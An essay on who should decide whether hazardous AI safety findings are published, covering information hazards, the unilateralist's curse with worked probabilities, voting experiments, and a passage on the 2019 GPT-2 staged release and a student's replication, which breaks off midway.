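# Who should decide what AI safety researchers keep secret: individual judgement, institutional rules and shared review

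## What counts as hazardous research, and who could decide

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through deliberate misuse, or because a system pursues goals its developers never intended. Most AI safety researchers come from computer science, where publishing papers and code is the norm. This openness has mostly helped safety research, since other people can check results and build on them. But some findings could do harm if they spread, such as a way around a model's safeguards, or an insight into how models work that would help a company build a more powerful one. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked for a policy on whether to publish such findings, and people still disagree about whether the researcher who made a finding should decide alone.

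The usual term for such a danger, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although that can also do harm. The danger can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. It can also lie in a general idea, since a competent physicist who hears that fission could make a bomb can work out the details. Drawing attention to information can be hazardous even if the facts have been public for years, because someone looking for ways to do harm has an enormous number of possibilities to search through, and pointing out a good one helps them.

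### One word for two dangers

Bostrom's definition covers harm to the person who learns something as well as harm to everyone else, and people in AI circles have used the short form "infohazard" for both. *Information Hazards*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives two very different examples: a formula for cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes people great mental harm.

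Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected to Bostrom's broad use of "infohazard" in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022). Reading the DNA sequence of smallpox would do Yudkowsky no harm, though the world is better off if nobody has it. A spoiler for a half-read novel is the opposite case, since the reader would rather not hear it. Yudkowsky wanted to keep "infohazard" for the spoiler kind, because the word had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" that would confuse a discussion of ordinary dangerous secrets. He chose "exfohazard" for those secrets. One commenter replied that biodefence specialists already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense and should keep it. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, a forum post from 2025, offers another label for the same category, Anders Sandberg's "external information hazards". The disputes over what AI researchers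 should publish are almost entirely about harm to the world rather than to the reader.

### How a safety finding can do harm

An AI system's capabilities are the things it can do, and a capabilities insight is a finding that helps someone build a more powerful system. Safety research can produce such insights unintentionally.

Suppose a doctoral student wants to detect language models that follow hidden instructions. She finds a group of connections in a small model that becomes active whenever the model picks up an instruction from earlier in the text. A monitoring program can watch that group and raise an alarm, which is a useful safety result. While testing the monitor, she notices that the group forms late in training, and that if she builds it in from the start, the model reaches the same performance with a third less computing. She can leave this finding out of her paper, but a good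 engineer who reads how the monitor works may well guess it.

Whether she should publish depends partly on technical matters, such as whether the saving and the monitor hold up in a model a thousand times larger. The rest depends on what other people will do. The big AI companies may already know the trick, or someone else may be six months from finding it. She would also have to guess how many safety researchers, if any, would use the monitor. Her training prepares her for the technical questions but hardly at all for these predictions. She also has a personal reason to publish, because she wants to graduate.

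A milder version of this has happened. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post, discusses H3, a language-model design that some safety researchers feared was a capabilities advance arising from interpretability work (the study of what goes on inside a neural network). The evidence is weak. One commenter thought H3 should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction, and another point in the discussion was that almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks come to nothing in the long run. But commenters listed exceptions, including residual connections, which carry a signal past a layer of the network unchanged, and layer normalisation, which keeps the signal's size under control. Both became standard parts of large language models. If most insights of this type lead nowhere and a few prove very useful, an author is unlikely to know in advance which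 kind she has.

Concerns about hazardous research extend beyond capabilities to alignment, meaning methods for making a system do what its developers intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because fine control over a system helps whoever has it. *Position* (2026) describes how censors could use the same methods, but rejects a halt to alignment research because models without safeguards also help criminals.

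Biologists have a longer record with dual-use research, which can serve both good and bad purposes, and one of their cases shows what information an author may lack. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that, while trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, they had added a single gene to a mousepox virus and produced a strain that killed even vaccinated animals. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, observe that microbiologists could judge well enough whether the same technique would work on smallpox. But the danger of publishing also depended on whether terrorists could get hold of smallpox, for instance from old Soviet weapons stocks. Governments classify what they know about that, so neither the scientists nor the journal's editors had the facts. *Prevention of the Development or Use of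 Biological Weapons* (2017) says more generally that predicting misuse takes "extraordinary insight into the minds and plans of nefarious actors". The doctoral student faces a similar problem because AI companies have unpublished research, the nearest equivalent of the classified information.

### Between silence and full publication

By 2018, computer scientists were arguing over whether to withhold any research at all. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University wanted researchers to publish potentially harmful work with a discussion of what might limit the damage. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought researchers should withhold such work in rare cases. Scharre's example was a harmful finding that is difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. The student's shortcut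 fits that description fairly well, since it may have taken her two years to find and can be explained in a paragraph.

She can also delay publication. People who find a security flaw in a computer program generally tell its developers first, and the public only after the developers have had time to fix it. This works when a fix is coming, as it may be for a trick that defeats one model's safeguards. A cheaper way of training models has no fix, so delay only postpones any harm, and it is hard to say when the delay should end.

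A researcher can publish part of a finding and withhold the code, training data or exact prompts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a similar approach for models of how AI might cause disasters, with general insights shared widely and detailed scenarios shared with trusted technical bodies. Withholding details works fairly well when the danger is in the data, but does very little if the idea itself is dangerous. Miller and Selgelid point out that the general idea of a discovery is often what matters, and that anyone skilled in the field can supply the method.

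A researcher can also share her work only with people she chooses, such as her supervisor and three colleagues. This takes almost no effort, and she can add people one at a time. But it relies on trust, and a stranger with an excellent reason to see the work will never hear of it. Under managed access, outsiders can apply to see the material. Someone checks who they are and what they want, and those who pass receive it under agreed terms. Most doctoral students couldn't run this vetting themselves.

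A researcher can also publish without publicity, putting the result where specialists will come across it and skipping the announcement and the alarming title, though she cannot take the finding back afterwards. Bostrom's point about attention gives a serious reason for doing this. Miller and Selgelid make much the same distinction between dangerous facts buried in the literature and a book that collects them and explains their use as weapons.

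Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, orders several of these choices by level of disclosure. The levels run from public release, through release with redactions and controlled access for vetted third parties, to delayed release, in which researchers announce at once that the material exists and why they are withholding it. The announcement lets other people question the decision. But, as Bostrom had noted, an adversary who sees an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable and look harder. If the hazard is an idea, even a careful announcement could reveal part of it.

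### Who could decide

The simplest option is to let the author decide. She knows the work best and can act the same day. *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of its dual-use risks, which would leave the decision with her but give readers an assessment they can dispute. She can also ask colleagues first. They will catch some blunders, but she chooses whom to ask, they probably share her outlook, and she is free to ignore their advice.

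A researcher's employer can decide for her by setting a written rule about what to keep secret. A rule treats similar cases the same way and is backed by her employment contract. But it also reflects the employer's interests, and a company may have commercial reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to safety.

Navaie proposes bringing in reviewers from outside the project. A committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one external expert in the subject. They would sign a form stating who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how harmful that would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which disclosure level they chose, and when to review the decision. Bostrom had given a reason to involve outsiders when he suggested that scholars very probably overrate the case for promoting their own field.

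After the reviewers, the journal or conference decides whether to publish. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018), writing about biology, says publishers have the final power over whether results reach the public. That power is much weaker in machine learning, because authors often post their manuscripts online before peer review.

The state is the last possible decider, and it can compel people who would ignore all the others. Its powers depend on the law. According to Miller and Selgelid, in 2007 the United States government could classify research only if it had paid for it, with exceptions for nuclear weapons and patent applications, while Australia's government had no such limit.

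Miller and Selgelid listed five options for who could decide in biology, and their list is still a good model for the AI debate because it separates the decision to do the research from the decision to publish it.

| Option | Who decides whether university research goes ahead | Who decides whether to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomy of the individual scientist | The researcher | The researcher and the editor |
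| 2. Institutional control | A committee at the university | The researcher and the editor |
| 3. Institutional and governmental control | A committee at the university, with compulsory licensing, training and staff checks | The researcher and the editor |
| 4. An independent authority | Local committees, with the authority above them | Local committees, with the authority above them |
| 5. Governmental control | Government has the last word | Government has the last word |

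Miller and Selgelid reject the first option, despite the argument that scientists are generally responsible people who understand their own work and that science may do best without interference. They give several reasons not to rely on scientists' self-restraint, including the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials carried out unethical research on human subjects for forty years. They add that even well-meaning scientists are not security experts, lack classified information, and work under a reward system that pushes them to publish. A government also has a duty to protect its citizens that it cannot simply hand over to researchers.

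The advantage of full government control is that it gives the decision to those with the most security expertise and the responsibility for using it. But Miller and Selgelid argue that governments naturally tend to overvalue security and expand their own control, at the expense of free inquiry. A government might even want dangerous research to go ahead with the results kept secret.

Miller and Selgelid drop option 2 as a weaker version of option 3, and find no decisive reason to choose between options 3 and 4. Their conclusion leaves more room for individual judgement than it seems to, because under option 3 a university researcher and an editor still decide what to publish. They admit that the pressure to publish and the lack of classified information remain, so two of their main objections to option 1 also apply to an option they accept. Option 3 is tolerable largely because it controls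 physical things, such as laboratories, equipment and samples of pathogens. AI safety research has far fewer physical things to control. A capabilities insight has no physical sample to secure, and the companies that worry people most already own the many computers needed to use it, so safety depends far more on the decision to publish.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any of these decision-makers will sometimes release a finding that should have stayed private and sometimes withhold one that should have been published, but the balance between the two mistakes depends on who decides. For example, if any one of several people can publish a finding, the most optimistic of them determines whether it comes out, so too much tends to be published. This is known as the unilateralist's curse.

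Published research can't be taken back, while withheld research can still be released later, which is a fair argument for waiting when in doubt. But withholding does damage that is easy to miss, such as when a defence goes unbuilt or another student spends two years rediscovering the same thing. Even after cataloguing the hazards of information, Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if there were none, because the benefits can be so much larger. Self-interest also gives organisations a reason to stay silent, and outsiders can't tell this from caution. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop suggested that without legal protection, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information that would make everyone more aware of a risk.

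Decisions made in secret are hard to check. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes from their access to secrets. Navaie worries that an exception for hazardous findings, without a procedure for applying it, could become "a cover for selective opacity". Navaie proposes that committee members sign a public log of each restriction, and that anyone be able to challenge a restriction before a new panel. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to one of the largest machine-learning conferences, would instead reduce what authors gain from secrecy. If they cannot show their evidence to anyone even in confidence, the claim may stay in the paper as context, but it cannot support a conclusion such as that a model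 is fit for release.

Open publication does not guarantee that anyone checks the work, either. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The study was very small and had only one reader, but anyone could have checked these papers.

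## The probability argument against deciding alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the unilateralist's curse and built a small mathematical model of it. Their first example is a group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. All the researchers want what is best for the world and disagree only about what that is.

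Some historical cases roughly fit this pattern. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. Other physicists were doing similar experiments and may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. They are more confident that the landowner Thomas Austin was wrong to bring a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

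### The formula

The model uses an idea from auction theory. If several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the company with the highest estimate wins, and the highest of several estimates is probably too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more bidders.

Suppose that N people know the same finding. Publishing it has a true value for the world, $V^*$, which is positive if publication does more good than harm. Nobody knows $V^*$, but each person has an estimate, which equals $V^*$ plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x.

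If $V^*$ is negative, a person stays silent as long as their error is smaller than $-V^*$, which has probability $F(-V^*)$. All N people stay silent with probability $F(-V^*)^N$. The chance that at least one of them publishes a harmful finding is therefore

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

If a finding has $V^* = -1$ and the errors in judging it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. One person acting alone would then publish it 15.9% of the time. With more people, all equally good judges, the chance that somebody publishes rises to 29.2% for two, 49.9% for four (Bostrom and colleagues read their graph as passing 50% there) and 57.8% for five. These percentages, and all others here without a named source, are our own calculations.

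If the five take a majority vote instead, they publish the harmful finding only 3.1% of the time, because at least three of them have to make the same mistake. If they average their estimates and act on the result, the figure falls to 1.3%. Bostrom and colleagues connect this to the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, under which a large group of fairly competent, independent judges is very likely to be right on average. The average estimate improves as the group grows, but the highest estimate, which determines the outcome when members act unilaterally, gets further from the truth.

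The curse depends heavily on how large the harm is compared with people's errors. Five people acting alone would release a finding worth −3 only 0.7% of the time, since one of them would have to misjudge it by three standard deviations. If their errors were also three times as large, the probability would return to 57.8%. So the dangerous cases are findings that are mildly bad, and findings that are very bad but extremely hard to judge.

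N is also hard to count, because it includes everyone who could release the finding on their own, even strangers who discovered it separately. The doctoral student with the cheaper way of training models may know that her supervisor and three colleagues have heard about it, but she can't know how many people at AI companies have found the same method. Biologists have the same worry about technical details that could help someone cause a pandemic. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that "it takes just one well-meaning scientist" to release such a hazard permanently.

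### When one person can block

Giving every member of a review committee a veto reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic reviewer then decides. Suppose a finding is worth +1, so the world would be better off with it, and any of five reviewers can block it. If each reviewer has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in the opposite direction, and their examples include the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, any of which can veto a resolution.

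The veto makes harmful publications much less likely. A finding worth −1 gets past five reviewers only if all of them misjudge it, which happens about once in 10,000 times. This protection might justify the veto in a field where most contested findings are expected to be dangerous, but if most papers are harmless and modestly useful, the veto would block more than half of them. It would rarely block very useful findings, however. Five reviewers with vetoes would block a finding worth +3 only 0.7% of the time.

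### From people to organisations

Most AI safety researchers work in a university group, a non-profit or a company, and researchers at several organisations may know the same thing. The table compares ways of deciding whether to keep a finding secret when five or 25 people know it. The 25 work in five organisations with five staff each.

| Who decides | A harmful finding (−1) gets out | A useful finding (+1) stays private |
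|---|---|---|
| One person | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Five people, any of whom can publish | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Five people, by majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Five people, any of whom can block | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| 25 people, any of whom can publish | 98.7% | almost never |
| Five organisations, each voting among its five staff | 14.6% | almost never |
| Five organisations, in each of which any of the five staff can block | 0.05% | 6.5% |
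| 25 people, by a single majority vote | 0.003% | 0.003% |

If 25 people vote within their five organisations, they are much less likely to release a harmful finding than if any one of them could release it. But even with a sensible vote in each organisation, the five together are about as likely to release it as one person deciding alone, because the most optimistic organisation still decides. Bostrom and colleagues make this point about countries. If everyone defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between nations, and the most permissive one is the most likely to go ahead.

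Internal vetoes look much better in the five-organisation case than they did for a single committee. If one organisation's cautious reviewer blocks a useful finding, another organisation may well publish it, so the finding stays private only 6.5% of the time. If only one organisation holds the finding, the same strict rule blocks it 57.8% of the time. How strict an organisation's rule should be therefore depends on how many others hold the same finding, which it may be unable to find out.

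### Shared errors

All of this assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose five researchers make exactly the same error, perhaps because they all learned from the same teacher that a certain type of finding is harmless. Then they either all publish or all stay silent, and they release the harmful finding 15.9% of the time whether they vote or act alone. The unilateralist's curse doesn't arise because nobody is more optimistic than anyone else.

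In real groups, people's errors are partly independent and partly shared. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, averaging five estimates gives a 9.8% chance of releasing the harmful finding, compared with 1.3% when the errors are independent. Adding more people hardly helps, because averaging can't remove the shared error. The chance never drops below 7.9%, however many people review the finding.

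A reader's comment under Hornbein's *The unilateralist's “curse” is mostly good* (2020), a forum essay critical of the whole idea, gives the example of a society in which 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from one guru. An action the guru approves of then seems to have broad support, although it rests on one person's judgement. AI safety is a small field whose members read many of the same forums and papers, so agreement among them may also reflect few independent judgements, and one reviewer from a different background may be more useful than five more colleagues.

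In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working version of the 2016 paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that majority voting can tolerate some correlation. They also distinguish the curse from ordinary optimism, which can cause harm without it. If everyone overrates the benefits of publishing, even one person alone is likely to release harmful findings. If everyone is too pessimistic, the curse can occasionally help by making publication more likely.

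### Talking it over

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Someone who wants to serve the common good should become less willing to act or block action alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this: deliberation, a stricter personal standard, and deference to the group.

Deliberation means sharing the evidence and the reasoning and hoping for agreement. In the model, people who pool everything they know make very few mistakes. In practice, deliberation takes time, people may not know who else has the finding, and they can still disagree after a thorough discussion. If the information is hazardous, they may also be disputing whether to tell anyone about the finding at all.

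Suppose the student is the only person who knows about the shortcut, and she describes it to three colleagues to get their opinions. If each of them remains free to publish, the number of people who can release it rises from one to four, and the chance of a harmful release under the model rises from 15.9% to 49.9%. Consulting them makes things safer only if they agree to accept the group's decision, or if the discussion brings their views close together.

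### A stricter personal standard

The second remedy doesn't require a researcher to discuss the finding with others. An experienced bidder at an auction bids less than their own estimate, because winning would mean that everyone else thought the prize was worth less. A researcher can reason in the same way. Her decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others who know the finding have probably decided against publishing it, which is evidence that she is too optimistic.

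Bostrom and colleagues work out how much stricter a researcher should be. They assume that the values of findings follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that people's errors have the same spread. With two people, each should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

If four people all raise their threshold from the ordinary zero to 1, the chance that they release a finding worth −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. The chance that a finding worth +1 stays unpublished rises from 0.06% to 6.3%. The four don't need to meet, vote or know one another's names, so careful individuals can correct a good part of the bias without any institution.

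But all four have to use the stricter threshold for it to work well. If only one does, the chance of a harmful release falls only to 41.8%. The calculation also requires estimates of how many people have the finding and how wrong their judgements tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the full calculation is typically infeasible, partly because people are not ideal reasoners and partly because the value of a real finding can seldom be expressed as a single number. A researcher can still follow the rougher rule that the more people could have published a finding and haven't, the surer she should be before she publishes it.

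### Deferring in action

Under the third remedy, a person may still believe that publication is right but leaves the decision to someone else. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". To show how little it requires, they give a deliberately silly rule under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. With five people, this rule reduces the error rate to 15.9%, the same as for one person. However, it gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement, and nobody would accept it.

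Their more serious suggestion is to follow existing laws and customs where these prevent people from acting alone. Biologists have created such customs, including a moratorium on some genetic research in 1974 and a later agreement among journals to screen risky papers. Where no custom exists, the people who could act can hold a majority vote and accept the result. If they can't vote, each can imagine the vote and publish only if they expect a majority to agree. The imagined vote helps somewhat even if people predict one another badly, as long as the optimists realise they are optimists.

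It is hard to decide who should have a vote. Publication may affect millions of people who had no say in it. A vote among those able to act can also be skewed, because some people never acquired the ability because they thought it was a bad idea. For example, AI researchers who avoid capabilities work on principle will rarely have capabilities insights, so a vote among those who do would leave out many cautious people.

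Outsiders can't vote on whether to release a finding without hearing it, and telling them may amount to releasing it. The 2013 version offers a way round this for imagined votes. The people who know the secret have the difficult task of imagining whether outsiders, if they knew it too, would want it released in the real world, where it is still secret.

### Can people reason this way?

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a later forum essay, examines the reasoning behind the stricter standard with a simpler model. A paper is either good or bad for the world, with even odds, and each person gets a private impression that is right with probability p. Suppose everyone plans to publish whenever their own impression is favourable. One of n people, with a favourable impression, then considers the only case where her choice matters, in which the other n − 1 people all had unfavourable impressions.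 The probability that the paper is good in that case is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n-2}}$$

With five people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, the chance that she is right when the other four disagree is only 3.6%, so she should stay silent if she takes their silence as disagreement. But the others can reason the same way. If they all stay silent whatever they think, she can learn nothing about the paper from their silence and should go back to trusting her own impression. If everyone does that, silence is again a sign of disagreement, and she again has reason to stay silent.

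The essay's solution is for rational people to publish at random some of the time. With 15 people, 75% accuracy and a requirement that the paper be more likely good than bad, each person with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%. By our calculation from the essay's formulas, somebody then publishes a bad paper 43% of the time, compared with about 99% if everyone followed their impressions. But a good paper also goes unpublished 18% of the time, while a majority vote of the 15 would be wrong only 1.7% of the time, whether the paper is good or bad. Randomising therefore reduces the curse, but still does far worse than voting.

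*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012) showed with a voting game that ordinary people find this kind of reasoning very difficult. A computer program picked a ball from a jar of red and blue balls. The subject didn't see the ball and voted on its colour along with two computer voters, whose votes depended on the colour. If the ball was red, both computers always voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with some probability and otherwise red. The subject knew these rules and won two dollars if the majority got the colour right.

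The best strategy is to vote blue every time, even if nine of the ten balls in the jar are red, because the subject's vote counts only when the computers disagree, and they can disagree only when the ball is blue. After several rounds without feedback, 79% of subjects still failed to vote this way. With detailed feedback, half of them failed. Esponda and Vespa then let a new group see the computers' votes before voting, and only 22% failed. When the people who had succeeded in this easier version then played the original version, 79% of them failed.

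The subjects could learn from what others had done, but most couldn't learn from what others would have done in an imagined situation. Both the stricter threshold and the imagined vote require that second kind of reasoning. Researchers might do better than people playing for two dollars a round, especially if someone explained the argument to them first. Still, the result is a good reason to prefer a real vote where one is possible, or a written rule that builds in the extra caution so that researchers don't have to work it out when they make a decision.

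Experiments with mock juries are a little more encouraging, and they are relevant to the veto. When a conviction requires a unanimous jury, any juror can block it. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, found that under this rule many jurors voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, as someone would to compensate for the power to block. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports the same behaviour in larger juries, though generally less of it than theory predicts. Esponda and Vespa caution against reading too much into such votes, because some jurors may vote to convict simply to avoid having the last word.

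If reviewers behave like these jurors, some will approve papers they have doubts about, so a committee with vetoes will block fewer useful findings than the 57.8% in the table. It could also let more harmful ones through. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, the game theorist Tim Feddersen argues that a unanimity rule may produce more mistakes of both kinds than a simple majority. Guarnaschelli and colleagues' laboratory results don't support half of this claim, since their juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

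### Mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may count against their argument, because much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who ignored their contemporaries. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. The 2013 version adds that, under the principle of conformity, Galileo should perhaps have obeyed the Church, and calls this implication embarrassing.

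They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the larger number who were wrong. They add that the relevant voters in Ellsberg's case could include the American public, who might well have approved. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse usefully offset that deference, whereas scientists today win prizes for being first and original. The last reply seems right about scientists' incentives, but it makes the case for conformity depend on how deferential a particular field already is, which the model can't measure.

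Hornbein thinks people already defer to others a great deal. They copy their peers, stay loyal to friends and fear losing funding or promotion, and a principle of conformity would add one more obstacle to acting alone. Hornbein's examples of admirable unilateralists include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Hornbein says people already understand the dangers in areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology, so anyone who wants to stop a publication should point to a specific harm.

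That last demand is reasonable when someone can state the harm. It is less helpful for a capabilities insight, because even specialists dispute the dangers and describing them may reveal the finding. Hornbein's examples also differ from the model, because Tubman and Schindler were not opposing well-meaning people who had estimated the common good differently. Only Semmelweis's case is mainly a disagreement about facts.

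A commenter on the essay raises the general objection that the model assumes everyone is trying to promote the same common good. If people have different values, or incentives they don't notice in themselves, there is no single true value for the most optimistic person to overestimate, so the conclusion that people act too often doesn't follow. The commenter thinks the argument works better within effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, because similar values brought most of its members together.

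This limits what the formula can prove, but the underlying problem may remain. Tavoni (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, describes a laboratory game in which each player could cool a shared planet, and players preferred different temperatures. They cooled it more than was best for the group. This can happen even if no player misjudges anything, because whoever wants the most cooling can impose it on the rest. When players could also counteract one another's cooling, the losses were heavy.

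The remedy changes when the parties have different interests. A company that gains from publishing has no reason to adopt a stricter threshold for the sake of others. A vote decides whose interests prevail, so it matters even more who votes. The 2013 version gives the example of mafia bosses whose cartel holds together better if each defers to the group. Similarly, a norm of deference among the few people who know an embarrassing secret would mostly protect those people.

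### Where institutions already do the work

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but doubts that it matters in most situations, because societies have long dealt with overconfident individuals and have built institutions to cope with them. Armstrong's example is a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, even if others in the same position would not, because it still has to go through many more tests designed to catch such dangers. Entrepreneurs likewise pursue ideas that most people think are worthless. Those people are usually right, but a market economy benefits from letting entrepreneurs try.

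In these cases the first person's decision isn't final, but a published AI finding goes through no later check. Once the student posts her paper, companies can use the shortcut without a regulator testing it first.

Armstrong lists three situations in which the curse still deserves attention. The first is weak regulation, as in the 1920s, when governments were not equipped to stop the sale of leaded petrol. The second is new technology, which seldom has good rules in advance. Armstrong thinks large technology companies need more caution than small ones, because they can get a product to a huge number of people before anyone can regulate it. The third is tail risk, a small chance of an extreme disaster. There is little data on such disasters, so people rely on their own theories and reach very different estimates. In the model's terms, their errors are large, which makes the curse stronger.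 Writing in 2016, Armstrong thought all three situations would apply to future AI.

Research with tail risks gets some review, but it may be the wrong kind. When critics challenged experiments that gave flu viruses dangerous new abilities, the researchers cited internal reviews and reviews by scientists with closely aligned priorities. Armstrong objects that scientists developed these checks for ordinary research. Reviewers who share the researchers' priorities probably share many of their errors too, so adding more such reviewers would do little to reduce the risk.

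## GPT-2 in 2019: two replications, two opposite decisions

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly small AI company in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of writing from the internet. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued them as a fluent news story that included a biologist from La Paz. AI researchers normally put their trained models online for anyone to download, but OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

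By the end of August, a student in Munich and two students at Brown University had trained their own versions of GPT-2. The Munich student kept his largest model private, but the Brown students put theirs online more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The larger versions generally wrote better. In February the company published a technical paper, some of the code and the smallest model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, explains that the company feared people would use the larger models for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure the decision was right,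 and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began to call the approach "staged release", which meant publishing the larger versions one at a time and watching what people did with each before deciding about the next.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and part of the code |
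| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple program for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a model contract for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews and gives the fullest account of how OpenAI reached its decision. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said staff grew uneasy as they tried out the model. Some wanted nothing released before the American elections of November 2018. That winter Cameron generated fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport and posted samples for colleagues, which alarmed them further. Staff also wanted to make a symbolic break with automatic publication. Then in January 2019 Google researchers mentioned that a related design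 might one day write long, realistic articles, and OpenAI's staff decided they should speak first and set the terms of the discussion.

OpenAI's policy team took a leading part in the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reports that the lead author of a well-known study of malicious uses of AI had joined the company and was heavily involved. Shevlane's account mentions no formal vote or outside reviewer. EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that the "unilateral decision" went against the field's custom of openness.

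That complaint is fair about the process, since one company decided for everybody who might have used the model. But OpenAI controlled only its own copy. Howard estimated that another group could train an equivalent in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. A group willing to take ten months could do it on about $20,000 worth of its own equipment. Howard expected the secrecy to last at least a couple of months.

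### The student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with this type of model. He described his project to replicate GPT-2 in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a blog post of June 2019. The project had taken him about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros. Google had given him free computing time for the main training run, and he later told Shevlane that it was worth around $43,000. He had already put his code online, along with a model slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had then published. He planned to release the full-sized model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

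Leahy set out his case in a long companion essay and asked readers to argue with him. He thought a public release might push people to deal with online misinformation sooner. He also described less lofty motives to Shevlane. He distrusted authority, assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and found the project more exciting because OpenAI had made the model seem frightening.

Leahy thought most of the people who replied agreed with him, so a majority vote among them would probably have led him to release the model. But Bostrom and colleagues recommend a vote among people able to act, and few of his correspondents could have trained a GPT-2.

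He had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with two of GPT-2's creators and Jack Clark, who headed the company's policy team. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. The call raised Leahy's opinion of OpenAI, but he still leaned towards release.

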